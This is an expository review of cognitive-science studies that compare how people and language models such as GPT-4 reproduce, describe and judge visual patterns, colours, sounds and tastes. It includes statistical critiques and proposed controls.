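- Shannon entropy depends only on the share of red tiles, p, and equals −(p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)). It is 0 for a board of one colour and 1 for an even split.
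- Local spatial complexity is the average uncertainty about a tile's colour for someone who knows the colour of a neighbour, taken over the eight directions in which a neighbour can lie.

Entropy and local spatial complexity can differ sharply. A checkerboard has 25 tiles of one colour and 24 of the other, so its entropy is almost 1, as high as that of a random board. Its local spatial complexity is 0, because each tile's colour determines the colour of its neighbours.

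On all three measures, boards from mixed chains were simpler than boards from vision-only chains, and GPT-4's boards were more complex than people's. Adding descriptions also simplified people's boards more than GPT-4's on every measure, and this interaction is the comparison that bears on reliance.

| Measure | Mixed against vision-only | GPT-4 against people | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | F = 6.99, p = 0.009 | F = 65.39, p < 0.001 | F = 4.08, p = 0.044 |
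| Shannon entropy | F = 65.94, p < 0.001 | F = 43.68, p < 0.001 | F = 8.09, p = 0.005 |
| Local spatial complexity | F = 151.49, p < 0.001 | F = 24.09, p < 0.001 | F = 14.63, p < 0.001 |

F compares the size of an effect with the ordinary variation among chains. If each of the 400 chains counts as one observation, the interactions account for about 1%, 2% and 4% of the variation that the other two effects don't explain. The result for Kolmogorov complexity would not remain significant after correcting for three tests, but the other two results would. So the difference between people and GPT-4 is probably real, but it is small.

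The chains also changed at different speeds, measured as the average share of tiles that differed from one board to the next. Mixed chains changed faster than vision-only ones for both people (t = 4.05) and GPT-4 (t = 7.01). GPT-4's chains changed faster than people's in both the vision-only (t = 6.97) and mixed (t = 10.87) conditions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's vision-only chains changed quickly because GPT-4 uses language by default, and language also speeds up mixed chains.

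The speeds fit the study's conclusion less well than the complexities do. Judging from the t values and the 100 chains in each group, adding descriptions raised the speed of people's chains by about 0.6 standard deviations and that of GPT-4's by about 1.0. Language therefore seems to have affected GPT-4's speed at least as much as people's. This comparison is rough because the standard deviations of the two groups may differ, and Kumar and colleagues do not report a test of whether the effect differed between people and GPT-4.

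The most frequent boards in people's mixed chains were patterns with obvious names, such as stripes and squares, while those in people's vision-only chains were harder to describe. GPT-4's most frequent boards looked easy to describe in both conditions, and they came up far more often than people's did. In one of GPT-4's conditions, two boards appeared 224 and 172 times out of about 1,000, while no board appeared more than 19 times in either human condition.

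### Other reasons for GPT-4's smaller change

Even if GPT-4's visual and verbal priors were identical, its representation of pictures would not necessarily be verbal. The theory concerns the overlap between the two priors, and overlap is symmetrical. GPT-4 might interpret pictures as it interprets descriptions, interpret descriptions with expectations learned from pictures, or use something common to both that resembles neither. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is equivalent to a statement about overlap. They base their further claim about language on how the frequent boards look and on a regression that predicted the complexity of GPT-4's boards from descriptions better than it did for people's.

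GPT-4's output format may have made its two kinds of chain more alike. In both conditions, it produced every board by printing rows of 1s and 0s, whereas people clicked or placed tiles. Language models are trained on many matrices of digits, and GPT-4's tendencies in printing them, such as repeating the row above, would affect both conditions equally. Some of the overlap in its results could therefore come from how it writes matrices rather than how it represents what it sees.

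A more obvious mismatch is that people had to remember a vision-only board after it disappeared, whereas GPT-4 still had access to the image while it was printing. Tamariz and Kirby (2015), in *Culture: Copying, Compression and Conventionality*, compared chains in which people had to memorise drawings with chains in which they could copy them directly. They concluded that learning makes drawings more compressible over time, while copying introduces random changes. GPT-4's vision-only chains therefore did not involve the memorising that seems to make people simplify drawings.

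This mismatch cannot by itself explain the main result, though. GPT-4 did not have to rely on memory, so its vision-only boards should have stayed close to their random, complex starting points. That should have made the simplifying effect of descriptions easier to see in GPT-4 than in people, but it was harder. The human conditions were not perfectly matched either, since Kumar and colleagues describe the five-second limit only for the vision-only chains. But memorising should have made people's vision-only boards simpler, and the mixed boards were simpler still, so the finding that words simplify people's boards looks fairly secure.

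Noise is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4's small change. In the vision-only condition, GPT-4 had to copy a visible board exactly, so every changed tile was an error, yet it changed more tiles per step than people working from memory. If it also misdescribed boards and misread descriptions, its mixed chains would have picked up random tiles at every step. Random tiles make a board more complex, which would offset the simplifying effect of descriptions. Noise would also explain why, in both conditions, GPT-4's boards were more complex than people's and its chains changed faster. A preference for nameable patterns does not obviously explain these differences.

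But GPT-4 can't have been drawing entirely at random, because with so many possible boards, random errors would almost never produce the same one 224 times. Some of its chains may have wandered while others got stuck. Xu and Griffiths point out that a chain whose members always choose the most probable interpretation and draw it perfectly will move to the average of the prior and stay there. GPT-4's answers varied less than different people's. Once a chain reached a board that GPT-4 reliably copied, such as a plain one, that board could fill all the remaining steps. The counts of frequent boards would then exaggerate any preference GPT-4 had.

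Part of the interaction may also come from the scale of the measures. Shannon entropy changes slowly near its maximum. It falls from 1.00 to 0.97 when the share of red tiles falls from 50% to 40%, but from 0.88 to 0.72 when the share falls from 30% to 20%. GPT-4's boards were more complex to begin with, so the same change in the share of red tiles would have changed their entropy less than it changed the entropy of people's boards. This objection doesn't apply in the same form to the other two measures, whose scales are harder to reason about.

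The theory concerns the whole distribution of boards, so average complexity tests it only indirectly. Horizontal and vertical stripes are equally complex, for example, so a chain could switch from one to the other without changing the average. If the checkerboard really appeared only in GPT-4's mixed chains, then GPT-4's visual and verbal priors differ too, and the average complexities don't reflect all of the difference.

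Kumar and colleagues also used short chains, of ten steps each. In Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, people saw a dot on a picture and then put it back from memory. The positions took about 20 steps to settle, in roughly 500 chains per picture. Kumar and colleagues argue that chains of people tend to settle faster than theory requires and that many chains compensate for short ones. But running more chains only gives a more precise estimate of where the chains are after ten steps, not of where they would eventually settle. In the two-pattern world, if copiers have a prior of 0.9 for one pattern and are 99% reliable, chains that start evenly split between the patterns reach a share of only 0.76 for that pattern after ten steps, and would eventually settle at 0.89.

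Langlois and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the word "prior". In their experiments, the dots gathered where people were best at noticing small shifts in position, with an average correlation of 0.82 after correction for measurement error. They conclude that the end state of a chain reflects how precisely people encode different parts of a picture. If so, people and GPT-4 might differ because they encode different tiles precisely, even if they have the same expectations.

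Kumar and colleagues note that a grid of tiles in two colours is a narrow domain, and that results might differ with realistic pictures. The grid probably favours language, since many simple boards have short names and no board contains shading, texture or curves. The study, released in February 2024, is also limited by its use of GPT-4, which is several generations old. No replication with a newer model seems to have appeared. The conference version, *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Machines Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, also compares people with GPT-4.

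Rerunning the experiment on a newer model might not help. A model that read a seven-by-seven board without error would reproduce the random starting board ten times in a row. Its vision-only boards would be very complex, and adding descriptions would probably simplify them greatly. By the logic of the original study, the model would then seem less verbal than GPT-4, even though only its ability to read the board had improved.

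### Controls that could tell these explanations apart

An easy first check is to measure errors at a single step. Researchers could have a model copy many boards once each and count the wrong tiles, then do the same for descriptions and for boards made from descriptions. They could also have the model copy a typed matrix as text. That task involves no picture, so any errors would come from printing the matrix, not from vision.

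It would also help to know whether the errors are systematic. In *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, Badham, Atkin and Castro (2019) had people rebuild random four-by-four grids. In their first experiment, people got 95% of the squares right immediately and 73% right after 15 seconds of arithmetic. The errors were more alike than chance would produce, as we would expect if people share a prior. If a model's errors looked like random flips, its chains would contain little information about its prior, however long they ran.

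Experimenters could equalise the noise by flipping, say, 15% of the tiles at random between steps, telling participants they had done so, and asking them to reconstruct the original board. The damaged board could stay in view throughout, for both people and models, so that nobody would need to remember it. Even a participant with perfect vision would have to rely on expectations to decide which tiles were wrong. Comparing a vision-only chain with a mixed chain at the same rate of damage would then be a fairer test of whether the priors differ.

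Several smaller changes would deal with the remaining doubts:

- People could type 1s and 0s while looking at the board, as GPT-4 did, to show how much the form of the answer matters.
- Some chains could start from checkerboards and stripes, and others from random boards. If the two groups still differ at the last step, the chains have not yet settled.
- A classifier could try to tell a participant's vision-only boards from their mixed boards. This would compare the distributions more fully than average complexity does.
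- Viewing time could vary. Langlois and colleagues found that shortening it changed the pattern of their results, while changing how long people had to remember the dot made little difference.

None of these would show that a shared prior is verbal. Testing that would require separating simplicity from nameability, using pairs of boards that are equally simple on all the measures but in which only one board has a common name. If a model relies on a verbal representation, its errors in the vision-only chains should turn other boards into the named ones more often than into their unnamed partners. People would need the same test, ideally with a measure of silent naming, because anyone who remembers a board as "stripes" has added a verbal step to a vision-only chain.

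### Loops of captions and generated images

Later studies have run longer chains with richer pictures, but only with models. In Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, the model LLaVA described a picture in at most 50 words, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a new picture from the description, and the process repeated for 100 rounds. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to a library with people reading, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across 700 runs from varied starting points, a clustering method sorted the final descriptions into just 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

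Hintze and colleagues then combined four captioning models with four image generators. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved at each step, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. The researchers measured movement by comparing the captioning model's successive descriptions, so a model with a more variable writing style would show more movement even if the pictures were the same. The result therefore does not establish that the words cause most of the drift. The instruction to use "vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged the storms and cathedrals.

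A different loop shows more directly how expectations fill in what a description leaves out. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, asked a captioning model to describe only what a person was doing or feeling. When the description doesn't mention someone's age, the image generator has to supply one. Over repeated rounds, the people in the pictures tended to become younger, and in the pictures of emotions they also tended to look more female.

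Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, ran five-round loops on pictures of common objects. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and DALL·E 3 made the pictures, even a single object disappeared or turned into something else 26.4% of the time. Among pairs of objects that did not always survive, the survival rate was almost uncorrelated with how similar the objects were in meaning (0.05) and only weakly correlated with how similar they looked (−0.18). Survival rates correlated at about 0.5 across systems from three companies, so the losses are not just accidents of one model.

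These loops are all mixed chains, and none of the studies ran a vision-only chain for comparison. A picture may drift because the description loses detail, because the captioning model misreads the picture, or because the generator draws badly, and mixed chains alone cannot separate these causes. The studies also had no human participants. Hintze and colleagues compare their 12 groups with the convergence of human storytelling and claim that diversity collapses further in the loops, but they did not ask anyone to describe and redraw the same pictures. People limited to 50 words might also lose the prime minister within a few rounds. Pictures can also drift without descriptions, as when Bartlett's owl became a cat.

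*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) had newer models, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL, describe a picture to an image generator and then correct the result for up to ten turns. The describing model could see the original throughout, so errors did not build up as they do in a chain. Mathematical and geometric pictures were the hardest to reproduce, which suggests that patterns like Kumar and colleagues' boards might still lose detail when current models put them into words. This study also lacks a human comparison, because people only judged the finished pictures. It therefore does not show whether they would have described a geometric figure any better.

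## Predicting a picture's complexity from its description

GPT-4's boards were more complex than people's. This could still be consistent with the idea that GPT-4 turns pictures into words, because some complexity is easy to describe. Stripes with a red square in the middle are more complex than plain stripes, but a short phrase covers the difference. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the boards' complexity was of this kind by trying to predict it from written descriptions alone.

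### How the prediction works

Every board first needed a description. In the mixed chains, a participant or GPT-4 had already described each board for the next reader. For the vision-only chains, a separate group of people described the human boards after the chains had ended, and GPT-4 described its own. People and GPT-4 received the same instructions, which were to use simple terms and at least five words.

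An embedding model called MPNet converted each description into 768 numbers. The predicted complexity, ŷ, is a constant plus a weighted sum of those numbers:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Kumar and colleagues divided the boards into five groups, or folds. They fitted the weights on four folds, predicted the fifth, and did this for each fold in turn. With about 1,000 boards in each condition, roughly 800 boards had to determine 768 weights. Ordinary regression could match those 800 almost perfectly by exploiting accidents of wording, and then do badly on the other 200. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It minimises

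Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σw²

where the first sum runs over boards, the second runs over weights, and a larger α means smaller weights. Suppose there is only one feature, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for three boards whose complexities are 22, 26 and 30. The best weight is then 8 / (2 + α). Without a penalty it is 4, and the formula predicts exactly 30 for the third board. With α = 2 the weight is 2, and the prediction moves towards the average, to 28. Kumar and colleagues chose α by a further round of cross-validation within the four fitting folds, so the test boards had no influence on it.

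They scored the predictions with R², which compares their squared errors with those of someone who ignores the descriptions and always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here are four test boards with an average complexity, ȳ, of 26.

| Actual complexity | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 4 | 36 |
| 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
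| 32 | 30 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | | 16 | 80 |

R² is 1 − 16/80, or 0.80. A perfect formula scores 1. On new data, the score can fall below 0 when the predictions are worse than guessing the average (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023, *The out-of-sample R²*).

### Results for people and GPT-4

In the published graphs, the scores appear to be very roughly 0.1 to 0.4, so the descriptions left most of the variation in complexity unexplained. On all three measures, they predicted complexity better for mixed chains than for vision-only chains, and better for GPT-4's boards than for people's.

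| Measure | Mixed against vision-only | GPT-4 against people | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | F = 19.28, p = 0.005 | F = 225.70, p < 0.001 | F = 65.67, p < 0.001 |
| Shannon entropy | F = 11.14, p = 0.004 | F = 10.24, p = 0.006 | F = 1.12, p = 0.31 |
| Local spatial complexity | F = 35.75, p < 0.001 | F = 8.84, p = 0.009 | F = 1.45, p = 0.25 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's boards are more complex than people's, but in a way that language can represent. If GPT-4 already handles pictures verbally, adding descriptions should also improve prediction less for its boards than for people's. It clearly did so only for Kolmogorov complexity. In the comparison of average complexities, however, the interaction was weakest for Kolmogorov complexity and stronger for the other two measures. The results of the two analyses therefore have the same general direction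 but differ on which property of the boards distinguishes people from GPT-4.

The F values also look more certain than they are. All but one of the p values match an analysis of 20 scores, one for each of five folds in four conditions. The scores aren't independent, because any two folds in a condition share three quarters of their fitting boards. The analysis also measures how much the score varies among folds of the same boards, not how much it would vary if the chains ran again. Researchers usually report R² without a standard error, which makes comparisons unreliable, so Hawinkel and colleagues provide one. With so few scores, the two non-significant interactions are also weak evidence that no difference exists.

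### Repeated boards and differences in spread

A formula can score well on test boards because the same boards were in the data used to fit it. In one of GPT-4's conditions, two boards made up about 40% of the total, and in the other the four most frequent boards made up about 24%. Random folds would put copies of these boards in both the fitting and test sets. Neighbouring boards in a chain also resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues do not report keeping copies of a board, or boards from the same chain, in the same fold.

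Suppose 400 boards are plain and have a complexity of 20, while the other 600 average 30 with a standard deviation of 5. A formula that predicts 20 for every plain board and 30 for every other board would have an R² of about 0.62, even though it could not rank any two of the 600. People's boards rarely repeated, so they would raise a formula's R² little in this way. To correct for repeated boards, one can keep all copies of a board, and all boards from a chain, in the same fold, or count each distinct board once.

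Even without copies, R² depends on how widely the boards vary in complexity. If the four boards in the earlier example had complexities of 23, 25, 27 and 29, with the same errors of 2, the denominator would shrink from 80 to 20 and R² would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, although the descriptions would be just as informative in absolute terms. Kumar and colleagues publish average complexities but not how widely the boards in each condition varied. GPT-4's chains may well have varied more, if some got stuck on plain boards while others filled up with random tiles. Its higher scores are therefore consistent with the possibility that its boards were complex because of noise rather than a preference for nameable patterns. Researchers could check this by sampling boards so that all four conditions have the same distribution of complexity, and by reporting the average error in units of complexity alongside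 R².

### Differences between the descriptions

GPT-4 described all of its own boards, presumably in a fairly uniform style, while many different people described the human boards. One person may write "scattered" where another writes "blobs", and a formula has to account for both. Bavaresco and colleagues found that machine captions often predicted brain activity better than single human captions of the same photographs, so the writing alone can make a difference.

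The best control would be to have people describe GPT-4's boards and GPT-4 describe people's. If GPT-4's boards remain easier to predict whoever describes them, the difference is due to the boards, but if people's boards become equally predictable once GPT-4 describes them, it is due to the writing. Several human descriptions of each board would also help, because averaging their embeddings would reduce the effect of differences in wording.

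A swap would also control for a difference in practice between the two human conditions. According to *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Machines Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, people in the mixed chains completed up to ten trials of describing or building boards. Someone who has struggled to build a board from a vague description may write a better one on the next trial. The people who later described the vision-only boards only wrote descriptions. Practice could therefore have raised the scores for people's mixed boards. GPT-4 presumably had no such practice, so this difference might explain part of the Kolmogorov interaction. One new group of people could describe boards from all four conditions in random order, without knowing where each came from.

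The embedding model might also suit machine-written text better. *Perplexity Trap*, a 2025 paper on search, argued that models which rank documents by their embeddings rank text too highly when it is predictable to a language model, as machine-written text tends to be. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, trace the preference to training instead and find that predictability itself explains little of it. On their measure, the model Contriever favoured human-written passages by 19.9% and 17.7% on two collections. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and passages, it favoured machine-written versions by 25.5% and 22.6%.

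This is only indirect evidence about MPNet, because a model can rank a text higher without capturing more of its meaning. But Bavaresco and colleagues found that the advantage of one type of caption over another sometimes depended on which model embedded them. Repeating the board analysis with several embedding models, including some without search training, would show whether GPT-4's advantage depends on the embedding model.

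Finally, a description can indicate how complex a board is without giving much other information about it. "A random mess" predicts high complexity quite well but is useless for rebuilding the board. "Exactly 24 red tiles" determines the entropy, yet about 63 trillion boards fit it. Length may also be informative, because an irregular board takes more words to describe. A regression on word count alone would show how much the embeddings add. Kumar and colleagues leave for future work which parts of the descriptions matter, such as spatial terms or metaphors. A more demanding measure is how many tiles a reader gets right when rebuilding the board from its description. The mixed chains already record this, but a fair comparison would need the same readers for people's and GPT-4's descriptions.

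### The same method applied to words

Researchers have similarly used embeddings to predict how people experience the things that words refer to. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (2019), 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words and phrases from 0 to 5 on how much they experience each through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small neural network, SENSE, to predict these ratings from embeddings that other models had learned from text alone.

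They used 34,110 of the entries, 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. With the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average, which gives an R² of roughly 0.43. A simpler method, which averages the ratings of the five words with the most similar embeddings, did about as well (0.015 with one type of embedding). Text therefore contains a good deal of information about which senses a word involves.

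Errors were lowest for taste and smell, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures these senses well. But the errors are low partly because most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so the ratings for these senses vary less. Judging from the spread of the Lancaster ratings, always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 0.015 for smell and 0.020 for taste, compared with 0.032 for vision and 0.039 for hearing.

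In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to predict ratings of 2,859 Chinese words from their embeddings. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 over the 11 scales, and was highest for vision (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39). Yet R² for taste was comparatively high. They attribute the mismatch to a weak signal in the embeddings and to skewed ratings, since over 80% of the words scored below 1 for taste and smell. The skew seems the better explanation, because a weak signal should lower R² as well. A regression that separates "breakfast" from "longing" can explain much of the variation in taste ratings, but may still put hundreds of tasteless words in the wrong order.

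Gupta and colleagues also tested invented words, which refer to nothing anyone could have experienced. They gave 281 students sets of seven and asked, for instance, which three related most to hearing. SENSE gave "crilollering" the highest possible rating for hearing. The students' choices correlated significantly with SENSE's ratings on 6 of the 11 scales, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not for touch or smell. The researchers had excluded invented words that were one letter away from a real word or shared its stem, but some still had familiar endings. "Caeduseousness", which SENSE associated with sensations inside the body, ends like "nervousness". People can evidently make some sensory judgments from spelling alone, though this doesn't mean they judge real words like "lemon" that way.

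### Available information and reliance

SENSE can predict that people associate a lemon with taste because writers mention lemons alongside other foods, even though people may base that rating on memories of tasting lemons. The prediction therefore does not show how people arrive at their ratings, or that a language model uses this association when it answers a question. Gupta and colleagues fitted their network to thousands of human ratings, and the models that supplied the embeddings do not contain that network. Models' own ratings of words are a separate kind of evidence.

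Similarly, descriptions of the boards could give a high R² even if whatever produced the boards had no verbal representation. Imagine a program that prints stripes half the time and random tiles the other half, without using any words. People would describe its boards as "stripes" or "random", and those descriptions would predict complexity extremely well.

Captions can also predict responses in the visual cortex of macaques. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared people and macaques who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. In high-level visual areas, embeddings of captions scored an average of 0.332 for people and 0.338 for macaques, while networks trained only on images scored 0.365 for people and 0.441 for macaques. The language model that best predicted human brain activity was a version of MPNet, the same type of model that embedded the descriptions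 of the boards.

To test whether copying relies on a description, researchers would have to compare each description with the copy. GPT-4 described its vision-only boards and also copied nearly all of them. If it copied from something like its own description, it should most often miscopy the tiles that the description omits or gets wrong. Tiles that are hard to see may cause errors in both, so its own description should also predict its copying errors better than another writer's description of the same board does. In a matching human test, the people who copy the boards would also have to describe them, and half should copy first so that writing the description could not influence every copy.

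## Judging sounds, tastes and colours from text alone

Researchers can prompt a language model to rate how alike two sounds or colours are, rather than fit a network like SENSE. They can then compare its ratings with those of people who heard or saw them. If a model trained only on text gives similar ratings, then text contains a good deal of information about how things look and sound, and a system can learn it from words alone.

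### Similarity ratings in six domains

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Each prompt described the task, gave three pairs of items with human ratings, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate from 0 to 1. The models received written specifications in place of sounds, tastes and colours. Colours, for instance, were given as hex codes, which state the amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). The researchers averaged ten ratings of each pair and correlated the averages with the human data.

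The version published the next year, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), highlights these correlations:

| Domain | Items | What the model received | Correlation with people | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | Decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | |
| Colour | 14 colours | Hex codes | 0.84 (GPT-4) | |
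| Consonants | Recordings of single consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.63 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Names, such as "quinine" | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Names | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | |

Reliability is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the participants. The researchers could calculate it only for the two sets of ratings they collected themselves, for pitch and consonants. They describe GPT-4 as on par with human performance on both, which seems to overstate its performance on consonants. Chance variation in human ratings limits how strongly any other ratings can correlate with them, but that limit is at least the square root of the reliability, or 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 was close to the limit for pitch and well below it for consonants.

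The other four datasets came from earlier publications, so the models' training data may have included text about them. For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one stimulus for another, rather than how similar they rated them. Marjieh and colleagues converted these confusions into similarities but still asked the models how similar the items were. This mismatch may have lowered the correlation for taste.

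### Recovering a colour wheel and a pitch spiral

A correlation doesn't show how a model arranges the colours. For this, Marjieh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. A computer moves points around until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. In a common version, it minimises

Σ(dᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of items i and j, mᵢⱼ is the distance between their points on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs.

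Suppose someone judges red and yellow to be 1 apart, and likewise yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, but judges red and green, and yellow and blue, to be 1.4 apart. These colours don't fit on a line. If red is at 0 and yellow at 1, green has to be 1 from yellow and 1.4 from red, and no position satisfies both. On a plane, the four colours fit almost perfectly at the corners of a square with sides of 1, because its diagonals are 1.41. The procedure finds this ring from the judged distances alone. With more colours, the square becomes a colour wheel, which is what the procedure produced from GPT-4's ratings.

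Similarities between pitches fit a different shape, a spiral with one turn per octave. Notes generally sound less similar the further apart they are, which alone would arrange them along a line. But Western listeners also hear notes an octave apart (12 semitones, or a frequency ratio of 2 to 1) as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings, like people's, jumped at exactly that interval. Bringing notes an octave apart closer together coils the line into a spiral.

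The published spiral is tidier than GPT-3's original ratings because Marjieh and colleagues replaced each rating with the average for all pairs separated by the same interval before scaling. The resulting table depends only on the interval, so the spiral's even coils add little to the finding that similarity peaks at the octave.

### Colour names in English and Russian

In a second experiment, which used 330 colours, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers looked at coloured squares and chose the best of 15 colour names for each. The models chose from the same names in both languages, but received the colours as hex codes.

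Marjieh and colleagues compared the results using the adjusted Rand index. It measures how often two groups of respondents agree on whether a pair of colours shares a name, corrected for chance agreement. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers and 0.54 against Russian speakers, while GPT-3 scored 0.39 and 0.35. The English speakers' groupings scored 0.73 to 0.75 against an earlier laboratory study, so GPT-4 matched the participants less closely than other people did. For example, GPT-4 chose "turquoise" most often for 46 colours, while people did so for 15.

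GPT-4 did reproduce the main differences between the languages. In Russian, it divided the blues and purples much as people did:

| Russian name | Colours for which people chose it most | Colours for which GPT-4 chose it most |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (darker blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* (lighter blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction between the blues, which suggests that a model can learn it without images. This is evidence only about naming. The experiments on Russian blues tested whether names affect a comparison that doesn't require them, and Marjieh and colleagues did not test for this effect in the models.

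### Whether training on images helped with colour

Marjieh and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model trained on images as well as text. If the images taught it how colours look, it should have improved on its predecessors more for colour than for sounds and tastes. For colour, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.15 above the average of the other models. The difference was 0.16 for both pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. The researchers conclude that better training on text produced the improvement.

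They then gave GPT-4 pictures of the colour pairs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's, compared with 0.84 when it was given hex codes. The comparison slightly favours the hex codes, because the researchers averaged repeated ratings for them, which reduces noise, but usage limits prevented them from doing the same for the pictures. Even so, seeing the colours gave GPT-4 no obvious advantage. It may have handled the pictures verbally, or it may have already learned from text nearly everything this task requires.

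### Computing or recalling the answer

The three highest correlations in the first table are for the domains in which the models received numbers, and the three lowest are for those in which they received names or symbols. A model can compare numbers without anything like a percept, and it may have learned how from the example ratings.

For loudness, the three example pairs differed by 0, 1 and 1.5 decibels, and their similarity ratings were 1, 0.51 and 0.35. Halving the similarity for every decibel of difference gives 1, 0.50 and 0.35. A model that inferred this rule could apply it to every other pair. The colour examples are nearly as informative. Standard arithmetic converts a hex code into an angle on the colour wheel, and the three pairs, which are 16, 65 and 162 degrees apart, have ratings of 0.76, 0.45 and 0.02. Recovering a colour wheel from ratings of hex codes is less surprising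 given that the angles can be calculated from the codes.

Nobody has shown that the GPT models used these rules, and the pattern in the table has other possible causes. Loudness varies along a single dimension, for example, and people agree less about consonants than about pitch. Marjieh and colleagues also ran several controls, which vary in how much they exclude:

- **Detuned notes.** Shifting the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone raised GPT-4's correlation for pitch to 0.95. This makes it unlikely that the model was looking up exact frequencies in a remembered table of notes. It doesn't exclude calculation, because the formula that converts hertz to semitones works for any frequency.
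- **Other colour codes.** The colour wheel survived when the researchers replaced hex codes with CIELAB coordinates. But CIELAB is a system designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look, which makes the calculation easier. GPT-4's colour naming got worse with these coordinates. This would make sense if it could calculate similarity from any numbers but had learned names mainly from web pages that list them beside hex codes.
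- **Colour names.** With the nearest standard web colour name in place of each code, the correlation was 0.79. Those names have fixed hex codes, so a model could in principle convert them back, though this seems a roundabout explanation.
- **Word associations.** People looked at the colours and supplied short tags for what came to mind. When GPT-4 received only the tags, the correlation was 0.53. No simple formula turns such tags into similarities, so this is the strongest evidence that ordinary words carry colour structure.

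When prompted to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons of notes an octave apart. These explanations may not describe how it produced the ratings, but they show that it had learned the textbook fact about octaves. When it was given exact frequencies, its ratings also peaked somewhat more strongly at the octave than people's did, as one might expect if it was applying the textbook rule.

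If the models did calculate the similarities, they learned the formulas from text, so the study still supports its more modest claim that the correlations set a lower limit on how much perceptual information language contains. The objection applies to a stronger claim in the paper, that models use text to form perceptual representations, because a rule for comparing numbers is not such a representation, even if it produces the right similarities.

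### Colour inside newer models

Two studies from 2026 examined models' internal states instead of their answers. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave open models such as LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-7B short prompts containing a hex code, a frequency in hertz or the name of a taste. They then compared the distances between the internal states with human similarity data. Colours formed a ring and notes formed an arc, most clearly in intermediate layers, and both patterns weakened in layers closer to the output. For tastes, the overall arrangement looked right, but the distances between individual pairs matched the human data poorly.

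The prompt gave these models no example ratings, so they did not learn the pattern from it. They could still decode the colour codes. When Singh and Chopra let the models continue the prompt for #9B081A, one continuation was "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is almost exactly what the code specifies.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) uses descriptions that people wrote for particular colours, such as "dark green" or "shark skin". It compares distances between the models' states for the descriptions with CIELAB distances between the colours. The measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two arrangements match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. For these descriptions, it stayed at or below about 0.2, peaked in the first few layers and then fell by about 80%. In Gemma-2-9B, it peaked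 at 0.40 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour word and at 0.10 for the rest.

The early peak may have little to do with perception. In a smaller sample, three of five models matched CIELAB best before their first layer, when each description was just the average of its words' embeddings. "Light green" and "dark green" would be close there because they share a word. The role of word embeddings might also explain why Singh and Chopra found little structure in early layers. A colour word has a meaningful embedding from the start, whereas a model has to combine the pieces of a hex code first.

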